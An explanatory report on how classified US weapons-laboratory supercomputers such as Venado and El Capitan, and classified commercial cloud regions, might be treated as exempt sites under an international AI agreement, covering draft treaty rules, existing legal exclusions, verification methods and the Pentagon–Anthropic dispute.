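# Government-owned classified supercomputers and classified commercial clouds as sites for AI computing exempt from an international agreement

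## What is exempt AI computing, and why does its location matter?

Exempt AI computing (exempt compute, for short) is computing that an international agreement on AI leaves wholly or partly outside its limits, declarations or inspections. A state that agreed to cap or monitor the development of advanced AI would probably still want to keep some military and intelligence computers to itself. The other parties would want assurance that the forbidden work had not moved onto those computers. No AI agreement with such an exemption is in force, nor is any agreement that caps or inspects AI computing in general. The evidence therefore comes from draft texts, AI laws that already leave out military work, and older arms control.

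Most proposals for an AI agreement concentrate on chips and data centers because outsiders can count them. A new training method fits in a short document, and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, fit on a few disks. But training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes thousands of specialized chips in large buildings with heavy power lines. The chips also come from very few suppliers. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each nuclear dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59.

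*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs. These range from satellite images of waste heat to chips that report their own location. The paper also describes how a state might evade detection, for instance by building a data center underground or inside a power plant.

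*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) provides figures for roughly estimating how much damage an exemption could do. It is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require monitoring of runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. It measures hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Scher and colleagues assume that such a chip runs at half its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, or roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At that speed, 16 chips would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the ban threshold, while 10,000 chips would reach the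 ban threshold in about 28 hours.

So one medium-sized exempt data center could undo a cap that binds everyone else. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of about three each year, so an exemption of fixed size would allow more capable AI every year it lasted.

### How existing AI law leaves out military work

Lawmakers have exempted military AI before, with little attention to hardware. The best-known exclusion is Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act of 2024. As Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* quotes it, the Act does not apply to AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of entity carries out the activities. *Recital 24*, part of the Act's statement of reasons, bases the exclusion on the EU's founding treaty,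 which leaves national security to the member states, and on the special character of defence policy. A later revision, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), changed two other paragraphs of Article 2 and added a new one, but left 2(3) as it was.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, has a convention on AI with two exclusions in Article 3. A party "is not required" to apply the convention to national security, but may choose to, according to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). Matters of national defence fall outside the convention altogether, and the drafters took the wording of that exclusion from the organization's founding statute.

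Neither exclusion frees a state from the rest of international law, and the national security exclusion has its own limits. Security work that interferes with human rights must still have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. The convention still covers ordinary police work, and it covers a dual-use system to the extent that its owner intends it for purposes other than national security. Article 3 does not require a state to tell the other parties which systems it has left out.

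The convention sets no limit on chips or training, so its value as a precedent lies in its wording. It is also not yet in force. It will enter into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), and Albania became the 21st signatory a month later.

Both texts base the exemption on purpose, regardless of who owns the equipment, so a government laboratory and a company under contract to a spy agency get the same treatment. That works tolerably well in a law about products, where an authority can ask what a system is for. Even there, Verfassungsblog argues, officials will struggle to separate national security from public security, and the Act leaves them with legal uncertainty.

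The difficulty is worse in an agreement about hardware, because the same chips can simulate a warhead, translate intercepted phone calls or train a frontier model, and an inspector at the gate would see the same building and similar power use in each case. Location matters because negotiators who want to exempt a purpose would probably have to exempt a place instead. The United States has two main kinds of site they could exempt.

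### The two kinds of site

The older kind is the government-owned supercomputer. The best-known examples are at the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The US government owns these laboratories, and contractors run them for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Their scientists use machines such as Venado at Los Alamos and El Capitan at Livermore to model how weapons behave and age. The classified systems are air-gapped, meaning no network connects them to the public internet.

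The newer kind is the classified cloud region, a group of data centers that a company owns and runs for secret government work, separate from its public cloud. Amazon operates several. An intelligence agency rents computing there much as a business rents from the public cloud, except that the staff hold security clearances and the network is isolated. The chips, the buildings and usually the land are privately owned.

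The two kinds of site also tend to hold different kinds of secret. A presidential order defines the three levels of ordinary US classification by the harm a leak could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Nuclear weapons information belongs to a separate legal category, Restricted Data, which Congress created in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept in the 1954 act. The 1946 definition, which Scher and colleagues reprint, covers "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" and data on producing fissionable material and using it for power, unless the authorities decide that publication would do no harm.

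Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it, even if a private person produced it. Because a statute establishes the category, a president would have less freedom to show this information to foreign inspectors than to show them an ordinary Top Secret file. These rules mostly affect inspections of the weapons laboratories, since a cloud region that serves intelligence agencies holds plenty of Top Secret material but may hold no nuclear weapons data.

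### Three strengths of exemption

"Exempt" can mean different things, and much of the argument over whether an exemption is tolerable depends on which meaning the speaker intends.

In an *undeclared exemption*, the state tells the other parties nothing about the site and nobody inspects it. This applies to hardware the approach that the AI Act and the Council of Europe convention already take. Its weakness is that the other parties can't tell a lawful secret site from an illegal one. If a satellite picks up an unknown data center with a large heat signature, the owner can say that it is an exempt site, so the discovery doesn't prove a violation. Secrecy may also do little to hide a large site, since Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find data centers down to around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are much less confident at 1,000, and expect the search to become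 quite difficult below 100.

In a *declared exemption*, the state lists the site's location and perhaps its capacity, but no inspector enters or measures anything. The satellite analyst can now match the building to an entry on the list, and an unlisted building becomes evidence of cheating. The other parties still have only the owner's word for what a listed building contains. Scher and colleagues include a similar arrangement in the second stage of their illustrative path to a treaty. The United States and China would exchange confidential yearly disclosures about their most consequential AI systems, covering purpose, hardware, and the locations and capacities of data centers, but not model weights or algorithms.

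In a *capped exemption*, the state declares the site and a ceiling on its computing, and inspectors check the ceiling from outside. They could meter the power supply, or count the equipment that passes the gate, as American and Soviet inspectors did at each other's missile plants. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so a site declared to hold 10,000 of them would need about 7 megawatts for the chips and more for cooling. A steady draw of 30 megawatts would be hard to reconcile with that declaration. Power is only a loose measure of computing, however, because newer chips do more work per watt. An owner who replaced old chips with new ones could raise the site's computing without using more power, so inspectors enforcing a cap in megawatts would also need to know something about which chips are installed.

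### A draft treaty without an exemption

The Scher draft contains detailed treaty articles with commentary, so it helps show how far treaty writers would go. None of the articles exempts military or intelligence computing.

Article II defines a "covered chip cluster" as any connected set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and its examples include "every supercomputer". Article V gives each party 120 days to gather its covered clusters into declared facilities. The party must register the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers if available, and update the register at least every 90 days. Private owners may keep their chips and large data centers may stay where they are, but all must accept monitoring. A party would have to register the chips in its weapons laboratories and classified cloud regions too.

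The rules on training are even harder for secret sites to meet. Anyone planning a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations must first report it and give staff of the treaty's technical body supervised access to the code and all the training data. American and Chinese inspectors must then be physically present and approve the run in writing. The commentary lists classified data among the things the staff would have to protect, so the drafters evidently foresaw this case. To train a medium-sized model on Restricted Data, a weapons laboratory would have to let Chinese officials into the building and international staff near the data, and it is hard to imagine the NNSA agreeing to that.

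Article VII of the draft does make one concession. Sites that are sensitive for national security may get more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and tighter security around visits. Scher and colleagues offer this as a compromise because militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, including at data centers that have nothing to do with AI. They acknowledge that unequal treatment could hurt the agreement if parties came to see it as unfair. Sensitive sites would still be checked, however, and the same article requires operators to switch off AI hardware wherever the available methods cannot give enough assurance, with no exception for secret sites.

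Two other provisions could work as exemptions in practice. First, the technical body may authorize larger training runs for activities that its director considers safe, such as medical technology, though none of the listed examples relates to defence. Second, inspections of *suspected* sites need consensus in an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection on its own soil. Blocking one would be risky, because the draft also lets parties sabotage or even bomb a facility on credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence there.

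One sentence in the commentary mentions treating AI data centers as military facilities. It is about whether data centers should be located away from cities, given how dangerous they might be, and the commentary leaves the idea to "alternative agreements". The sentence does not propose an exemption, though a reader could mistake it for one.

The missing exemption may not imply much, because Scher and colleagues start from the view that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone. On that premise, no site is safe to leave out. They also say that the political will for their treaty does not exist. A milder agreement that required only notice of the largest training runs could still work with some compute exempt. Belfield thinks international governance can focus on the five to ten biggest companies, which would mostly leave out the weapons laboratories but cover some of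 the firms that own classified clouds.

### Fencing, declaring and verifying

If negotiators did want an exemption, they would have to ask three things of any site they proposed for it.

*Fencing* means keeping exempt and monitored computing separate. Chips, model weights and training jobs should not be able to move between them unnoticed. A fence can be physical, like a wall and an air gap, but it also requires records. If one organization buys chips for both sides, someone has to track which chips went to each.

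*Declaring* means stating what exists, where it is and what it is for. It is hard to write a declaration that is detailed enough to be useful to the other parties but reveals nothing the state needs to hide. A chip count might be harmless at one site but reveal the scale of an intelligence program at another.

*Verifying* means checking that statement. It includes checks from the perimeter, signed reports from the chips, and managed access, in which the host may cover secret items but inspectors still get their question answered.

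A site can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. An isolated government building may be easy to fence off, but its owner may refuse to disclose how many chips it holds. A company may keep an exact inventory but still share spare parts, engineers and software between its classified and public data centers.

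## Which AI models run on the weapons laboratories' supercomputers?

The best-documented case is OpenAI's o3, which runs on Venado, a classified machine at Los Alamos. For El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, the published evidence shows only open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, although it is often said to run frontier companies' models as well.

### Venado and OpenAI's o3

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Nvidia built Venado with the laboratory in 2024. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), it has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper superchips, each of which joins a general-purpose processor to a Hopper accelerator, the same family of AI chip as the H100. It also has 920 Grace CPU superchips, which contain only general-purpose processors. Some press reports give the combined total of 3,480 superchips, which overstates the AI hardware by about a third. With 2,560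 Grace Hopper superchips, Venado is still far above the 16 H100-equivalents at which the Scher draft would begin to require registration.

OpenAI and the laboratories announced their agreement on 30 January 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) states that the company would work with Microsoft to install o1 or another model in the same series on Venado, for scientists at all three weapons laboratories. The models in this series are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The same day, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would move Venado to a classified network.

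In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Joshua Keating wrote after visiting the laboratory in January 2026, is the fullest account of what happened.

Accounts differ on when Venado changed networks. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), dated 8 May, describes the move as happening then. The laboratory's 11 June newsletter, *Laboratory partners with OpenAI to advance national security* (2025), mostly repeats the January announcement, so it is poor evidence that the move had not yet happened. On 28 August the laboratory put the move "earlier this year", while Vox dates it to August itself. It seems safe to say that Venado moved between May and August, possibly in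 stages. If Vox has the order right, o3 spent its first months on general science and was exposed to weapons data only afterwards.

The laboratories now use Venado for work such as studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats. Demand for o3 was heavy from the start. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that people came to depend on it surprisingly quickly.

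Public figures on use are harder to find. In 2026 Los Alamos National Laboratory marked the partnership's first year with a story whose summary reports "increased use of super intelligence models on Venado". Los Alamos now also files ordinary machine-learning research under the heading "Super Intelligence", so the phrase is less alarming than it looks. The plural "models" doesn't show that OpenAI has delivered something newer than o3, because the laboratory's August 2025 headline also said "models" and o3 was the only one named. The version that NNSA (2025) published mentioned only the "o-series". Whether OpenAI has delivered a newer model matters for judging what an exemption would cover, because o3 dates from the spring of 2025 and is well behind the frontier by now.

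### How a closed model gets onto a government machine

Most customers use o3 by sending questions to a data center that OpenAI or a cloud company controls. An air-gapped machine can't connect to those data centers, so OpenAI had to hand over a working copy of the model. OpenAI and Los Alamos have described parts of the process, and the rest follows from how large models and classified networks generally work.

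The first step is to bring in the model's weights. OpenAI keeps the size of o3 secret, but a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up about a terabyte and fit on a single ordinary drive. The guards were there because a thief with the weights and enough chips could run the model without OpenAI's permission. Laboratory security staff would normally check the drives for malicious code before connecting them to anything classified. Once drives have been connected to a classified network, they generally stay inside the laboratory or are destroyed.

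Model weights need serving software to run. This software loads the weights into the accelerators' memory, divides the model among several chips, queues incoming questions and returns text. Free programs do this for open-weight models, but a closed model needs code that fits its unpublished design, and someone had to make that code work on an HPE supercomputer. This may be why OpenAI brought in Microsoft, then its preferred supplier of computing, though OpenAI does not detail Microsoft's share of the work. The handover exposes more than the weights, because an administrator who can read the serving code can learn a good deal about how the model works.

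Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia use o3 from their desktop computers and, according to Vox, talk to it much as the public talks to ChatGPT. The laboratory needs tighter access controls than ChatGPT does, because a security clearance does not entitle its holder to read every weapons file.

Los Alamos has published little about its controls, but *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (Westlund, 2026) describes how Livermore's computing center handles the same problem for the models it offers. The software verifies the user's identity, searches a document store for passages relevant to the question, and gives the model both the question and the passages. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a model answer from secret documents without further training, so the secrets stay in the document store and the model's weights don't change.

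Updates are slow because each new version sent to Venado presumably has to be delivered, checked for security and tested again. OpenAI can swap in a better model or correct a fault on its public service overnight. An air-gapped site will therefore tend to run older models than the company's paying customers do, unless the government arranges frequent deliveries.

Once the model is running on the laboratory's closed network, OpenAI learns what the scientists are doing only if the laboratory tells it or if employees with clearances go and look. The network sends no usage data back to the company. On its own servers, by contrast, OpenAI can record what users type, look for signs of misuse and close accounts.

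For nuclear security work, OpenAI committed to "careful and selective review of use cases" and to safety consultations from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. The commitment does not specify who does the reviewing, whether the review comes before the work starts, or whether OpenAI can refuse a use. A use case is also a broad category, such as "plutonium aging", so approving one provides much less oversight than reading the questions that scientists type.

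Los Alamos obtained a frontier model without training one, so an international cap on training runs would not have stopped the delivery of the weights in briefcases. The laboratory can now run as many copies as its chips allow, and it might be able to train the model further on its own data if the contract and the software permit. Vox describes the records of more than 1,000 American nuclear tests as training data for AI at Los Alamos, but does not report that anyone has trained o3 on them. Negotiators would have to decide whether an exemption for a site also covers finished models that come in from monitored companies, and whether the companies must report the deliveries.

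### What runs at Livermore

El Capitan is much larger than Venado. Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025) gives its cost as $600 million and its power use as 30 megawatts. HPE built it around AMD's MI300A, a chip that combines a general-purpose processor and an accelerator in one package. Its peak speed is 2.79 exaflops, or 2.79 quintillion calculations a second. Science & Technology Review's *Introducing El Capitan* (2024) puts that at more than 22 times the speed of Sierra, an earlier Livermore machine.

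Vox's figure of about 10 exaflops for Venado almost certainly refers to the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, because Venado ranked only 22nd in the world when Vox published the figure. Supercomputer rankings are based on 64-bit arithmetic, which physics simulations usually need. The figure therefore doesn't show that Venado is the faster of the two machines, and anyone comparing them for an AI agreement has to use figures for the same kind of arithmetic.

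Scientists use El Capitan mainly to simulate in three dimensions how nuclear weapons perform, so they can vouch for the weapons without test explosions. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also lists fusion research, nonproliferation and counterterrorism among the supercomputer's uses. At the dedication in January 2025, Bradley Wallin, a deputy director of the laboratory, said staff were still exploring what part AI would play.

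In July 2025 Anthropic made its Claude chatbot available to the whole of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory through Claude for Enterprise, a subscription service for organizations. Giving employees accounts does not put the model's weights on a laboratory machine, but the deal may be the source of the belief that El Capitan, the laboratory's most famous computer, runs models from frontier companies. The belief is easy to form because Washington Technology's *Anthropic’s Claude for Enterprise expands deployment at Lawrence Livermore* (2025) listed nuclear deterrence and high-performance computing among the fields in which staff would use Claude, and Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* presented the deal as a contribution to national security.

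The best evidence about Livermore's own hardware is the set of slides that Westlund prepared for an outside review of the computing center in April 2026. They set out three ways for staff to use a language model:

- The center hosts an open-weight model itself, at no charge to its users. It is available on three networks, including the Secure Computing Facility, which is the classified one.
- Staff may run models of their own choosing on the center's hardware, with help from the center to do it safely.
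- Staff may reach leading commercial models through an outside connection, with an allowance of $500 a year each. These models meet FedRAMP High, the strictest of the US government's standard security levels for unclassified cloud services, and staff may use them only for controlled unclassified information, meaning material that is sensitive but not secret.

So in April 2026 Livermore offered commercial frontier models only on the unclassified side, and its standard offering for classified work was an open-weight model. The slides don't identify that model. Two of the center's tools have names that play on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, but this is weak evidence that the model is Llama. The slides also don't show that the model runs on El Capitan's chips, since the center has other classified machines. A diagram of services that laboratory software can call includes the label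 "o3" but doesn't specify a machine or network for it. The label is weak evidence for a second copy of o3, because Livermore scientists can already use the model on Venado.

The claim that El Capitan runs frontier companies' models still lacks support. Through early December 2026, none of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's computing headlines reports a closed model from a frontier company on the machine. They do include a project that used El Capitan to predict protein structures at great speed. That is AI on a very large scale, but the software comes from the scientific community and does very different work from Claude or o3. The laboratory could have installed a closed model quietly, but Los Alamos and OpenAI publicized their arrangement heavily, and a similar deal for the world's fastest supercomputer would have been even bigger news.

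An outsider can learn little about the classified machines from the number of laboratory employees who use AI. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says that nearly all its employees use LivChat, its own chat tool. Sandia has offered its staff a similar tool since May 2024 for unclassified questions, including sensitive ones (Sandia National Laboratories 2025).

Open-weight models are easier for the laboratory to host but harder to track. Staff can download the weights on an ordinary computer and carry them across the air gap without the developer knowing, so no supplier reviews use cases or reports a delivery to inspectors. The center also provides hardware and ready-made software for staff who want to train or adapt models on the laboratory's own data. An exemption for Livermore would therefore cover some training as well as the use of finished models, even if the training so far is small.

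### AI and physics on the same chips

Venado and El Capitan are both used for AI and physics simulation, and each kind of work helps the other. A weapons simulation splits an object into millions of small cells and calculates, moment by moment, how pressure, heat and motion pass between them. Grider described the work to Vox as giving a weapon a "disease" and then blowing it up a thousand different ways. Scientists can train a neural network on data from many runs until it predicts the result of a new one in a fraction of the time. They then use the full simulation to check the important predictions.

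Language models are starting to join this loop. One of Westlund's diagrams links them to Slurm and Flux, the programs that assign jobs to a supercomputer's chips. A scientist could then ask a model to set up a batch of simulations, let the machine run them overnight, and have the model sort the results in the morning. In June 2026, NNSA announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle that its laboratories and the Kansas City plant developed using AI, supercomputing and 3D printing (NNSA 2026). It might not be useful to ask how much of the computing behind it was "AI".

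Exempting only weapons simulation would mean sorting the jobs on El Capitan hour by hour, using logs that are probably classified. Simulation could not be distinguished from AI work by the type of chip. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told reporters at the dedication that El Capitan and the machines that train AI use "basically the same building blocks".

Lynx, which entered production at Livermore in June 2026, has 952 nodes with Intel Xeon processors, which are general-purpose chips poorly suited to training large models. In Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore*, a Livermore strategist said that Lynx would handle some classified work, that simulation was its "bread and butter", and that staff were still working out how to use AI on it. A rule that exempted "weapons laboratory supercomputers" as a class would treat Lynx and El Capitan alike,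 although only El Capitan should worry the other parties much. A rule based on AI accelerators would distinguish between them.

Classifying a supercomputer can also interrupt the laboratories' other research, as happened with Venado. In its first year, Venado was on an open network, and scientists used it for research on new materials, disease treatment and the power grid. One team at Los Alamos National Laboratory trained models of the forces between atoms, and hoped eventually to have a single model that could describe any material, even in extreme conditions. Another team there wanted to connect several scientific models to AI agents and automate parts of research. The laboratory had always intended to move Venado to the secure network, but the move cut off some projects that were still running. Vox gives this as a major reason for the laboratory's next two machines, Mission and Vision,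 which NNSA is buying from HPE and Nvidia (NNSA 2026). One is for weapons research and the other is for more open science.

Livermore handled the same problem by buying a second, smaller machine for unclassified work. El Capitan also did open research before its classified work began, including a tsunami warning project that won the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in supercomputing. The second machine, Tuolumne, has the same design as El Capitan at a tenth of the size, and it remains unclassified.

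Venado's history also shows how quickly a declaration could go out of date. When the OpenAI deal became public in January 2025, Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) described Venado as a machine for materials science, astrophysics and renewable energy. By the end of August, with the same chips, it was a classified weapons computer running a frontier company's model.

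## What is a classified commercial cloud region, and which AI models does it run?

In cloud computing, a region is a group of data centers in one part of a country that a company runs as a single pool. Customers rent processors, storage and software from the pool and rarely know which machine does their work. A classified region provides the same services for secret government work.

Amazon has run classified commercial cloud regions the longest. According to heise's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*, it opened its first Top Secret region in 2014 and its Secret region in 2017, which made it the first commercial cloud provider accredited at every classification level. Amazon's GovCloud region, which dates from 2011, handles sensitive but unclassified work. Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion on government computing across all three kinds of region, so only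 part of that money is for classified work.

### How a region works

Amazon owns the chips in its regions and supplies the software that manages them. Some are Nvidia chips, and others are Trainium, an AI chip that Amazon designs. The government owns the data and decides which of its employees may log in. Before anyone may put classified data in a region, the government must accredit it, which means that security officials examine the region and accept the remaining risk.

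Heise describes Amazon's government regions as physically and logically separate from its commercial cloud. Physical separation means different equipment. Logical separation means different accounts, passwords and copies of the control software, so an engineer logged in to the public cloud can't reach a classified server. The Top Secret regions also have an air gap, but analysts in distant offices can still reach them over the government's own secret networks.

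The need for cleared staff complicates repairs. If the engineer who wrote a faulty program has no clearance, a cleared colleague has to reproduce the fault inside the region and describe it to the engineer without revealing classified information.

Software updates have to cross the air gap too. A cloud company develops most of its software for the public cloud, then transfers copies to the classified side, usually on removable drives or through a data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction. Staff on the classified side scan the package, test it and install it. Model weights can travel the same way. Cloud companies move software into their classified regions routinely, whereas OpenAI's delivery of o3 to Venado was a special operation, so new models should reach a region more easily than they reach a weapons laboratory.

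Several agencies share the hardware. Software divides a server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, and each agency has its own accounts and encryption keys. A chip can serve one agency in the morning and another at night. Sharing saves money because the agencies aren't all busy at the same time. But it also means an agency may not know how much the others use, and only the company is sure to know how many chips the whole region holds.

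Agencies can train models in a classified region as well as run them. Amazon offers them SageMaker, its service for training models, and Bedrock, its service for running finished models and agents. An agency with enough money and a large enough chip allocation could in principle train its own model there.

Microsoft, Google and Oracle also sell cloud computing at the Secret and Top Secret levels. Microsoft's Azure Government Secret and Azure Government Top Secret are the closest equivalents to Amazon's regions, and Oracle has isolated regions of its own. Google also sells an air-gapped version of its cloud that a customer can install in its own building. The government may therefore own the site of a commercial cloud while Google supplies the technology.

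### Two newer arrangements

On 30 June 2026, NNSA launched a cloud with Amazon for Secret/Restricted Data, which is nuclear weapons information at the Secret level (NNSA, 2026). This made the distinction between the weapons laboratories and the commercial cloud less clear. NNSA describes the cloud as the first to receive enterprise authorization for such data. That presumably means one approval covers all of NNSA's sites, so an earlier cloud may have held the same kind of data under a narrower approval.

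The new cloud is meant to let the laboratories that design weapons and the plants that make them use the same tools. Its uses include digital engineering, data analysis, and "advanced computing and simulation", which is also the purpose of the laboratories' supercomputers. It will also host NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a national program President Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to science.

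The announcement doesn't make clear whether the equipment is in one of Amazon's own regions or on government property. It quotes David Appel, an Amazon vice president, referring to the company's "purpose-built government cloud infrastructure". The phrase slightly suggests an Amazon region, but could also describe Amazon equipment at a government site.

The equipment's location matters for inspections because, if it is in an Amazon region, the legal limits on showing Restricted Data to foreigners would apply at a company's data center as well as at the laboratories. Wherever the equipment is, an exemption that listed only government-owned supercomputers would probably miss some of the computing used for nuclear weapons.

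A month later CoreWeave, a company that rents AI chips to the largest AI developers, announced a different way to supply classified computing. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan to run CoreWeave's cloud for intelligence agencies and the Defense Department inside Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), sealed rooms or buildings that the government has accredited for storing and analyzing intelligence.

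CoreWeave knows how to run large numbers of AI chips but lacks experience with secret facilities. Its partner Leidos, a defense contractor, would handle accreditation, secure architecture, cyber operations and the connection to the agencies' work. Constantin argues that clearance is scarcer than chips here. He adds that CoreWeave has a commercial reason to want government customers, because a few giant clients provide most of its business.

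In Amazon's model, one company largely controls the building, the chips and the operating staff. Under the CoreWeave plan, one party might own the secure building, while CoreWeave owns the chips and Leidos keeps the site accredited. These sites could also be smaller and more scattered than cloud regions. If negotiators defined exempt sites as "classified cloud regions", they would have to decide whether a room of CoreWeave's chips counted as one.

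### Models on the Defense Department's classified networks

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, sorts cloud systems by Impact Level. Level 6 handles information up to Secret, and Level 7 handles more restricted data. On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements to bring commercial AI onto networks at both levels. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, the companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Reflection, and Oracle joined after the first announcement. SpaceX is on the list because it now includes xAI, which develops the Grok models.

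Of the eight companies, OpenAI, Google and xAI develop closed models that compete at or near the frontier. Nvidia and Reflection are better known for open-weight models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle matter here mostly because they own clouds that can run other companies' models, although Amazon also has its own Nova models.

The department did not say when the models would arrive and described the permitted use only as "lawful operational use". Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, complained about this in July. Her office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) accuses the department of releasing virtually no details of the contracts.

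The best evidence of actual use comes from officials. In September, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that troops using Maven, a military data system from the software company Palantir, had preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's Claude and had found Grok much faster than either (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael had a strong reason to praise Claude's replacements, so his ranking is weak evidence of which model is better, but his remark shows that ChatGPT and Grok were both in use.

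The public evidence on Google's Gemini mainly concerns contracts. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) confirmed in April that a new contract allowed Gemini to be used in classified settings.

The models on GenAI.mil, the department's general chat service, are a poor guide to what runs on secret networks. ChatGPT was added on 31 August 2026, but *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the approval was for unclassified work. The department plans to extend GenAI.mil to Levels 6 and 7, though.

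It is less clear which of these models run in Amazon's regions. Amazon told agencies to expect Nova, Claude and open-weight models there. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud the government uses when it made its deal with the department in February 2026. The May announcement named companies and security levels, which is not enough to match each model to a data center. A declaration that listed only buildings and chips would not show which models run where either.

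### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic was the first AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified systems. Its contract barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had accepted those limits in July 2025, according to Senator Warren's office. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed the policy, writing in a memo that the Pentagon would contract only with AI companies that offered their models for "any lawful use".

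Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline based on a later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept the new terms within three days. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", a label the government usually reserves for foreign companies. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from the department's systems within 180 days.

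The Pentagon argues that the law should set the limits on military software and that suppliers should not add their own. A commander who depends on a model needs to know that it won't refuse or stop working during an operation. Michael has also argued that relying on a single model was a mistake, whichever company made it, because the lead among AI companies changes so often.

Anthropic replies that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also says that the government punished it for expressing these views and that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

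Two courts have reached opposite results because Hegseth used two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding it to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company.

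On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the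 executive in three major cases since 2018.

The slow removal of Claude may matter more for an AI agreement than who wins in court. The 180 days ran out on 2 September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. So the military kept running Claude on secret systems for more than six months after breaking with Anthropic. Anthropic either could not switch the model off or chose not to. Other parties to an agreement should probably assume that the government can keep using a finished model for some time after its supplier objects.

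A supplier still has some influence after delivery. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and that training is part of the weights, so it works without any connection to the company. This is why the judges could worry about an "overly constrained" model on a network that its maker can't reach. Further training can weaken these refusals, so they constrain a host only as long as it doesn't change the weights.

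### What OpenAI and Google kept

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work on 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes part of the contract, which lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes", close to the wording Anthropic refused. OpenAI still names three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also asked the government to offer all AI companies the same terms and said that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

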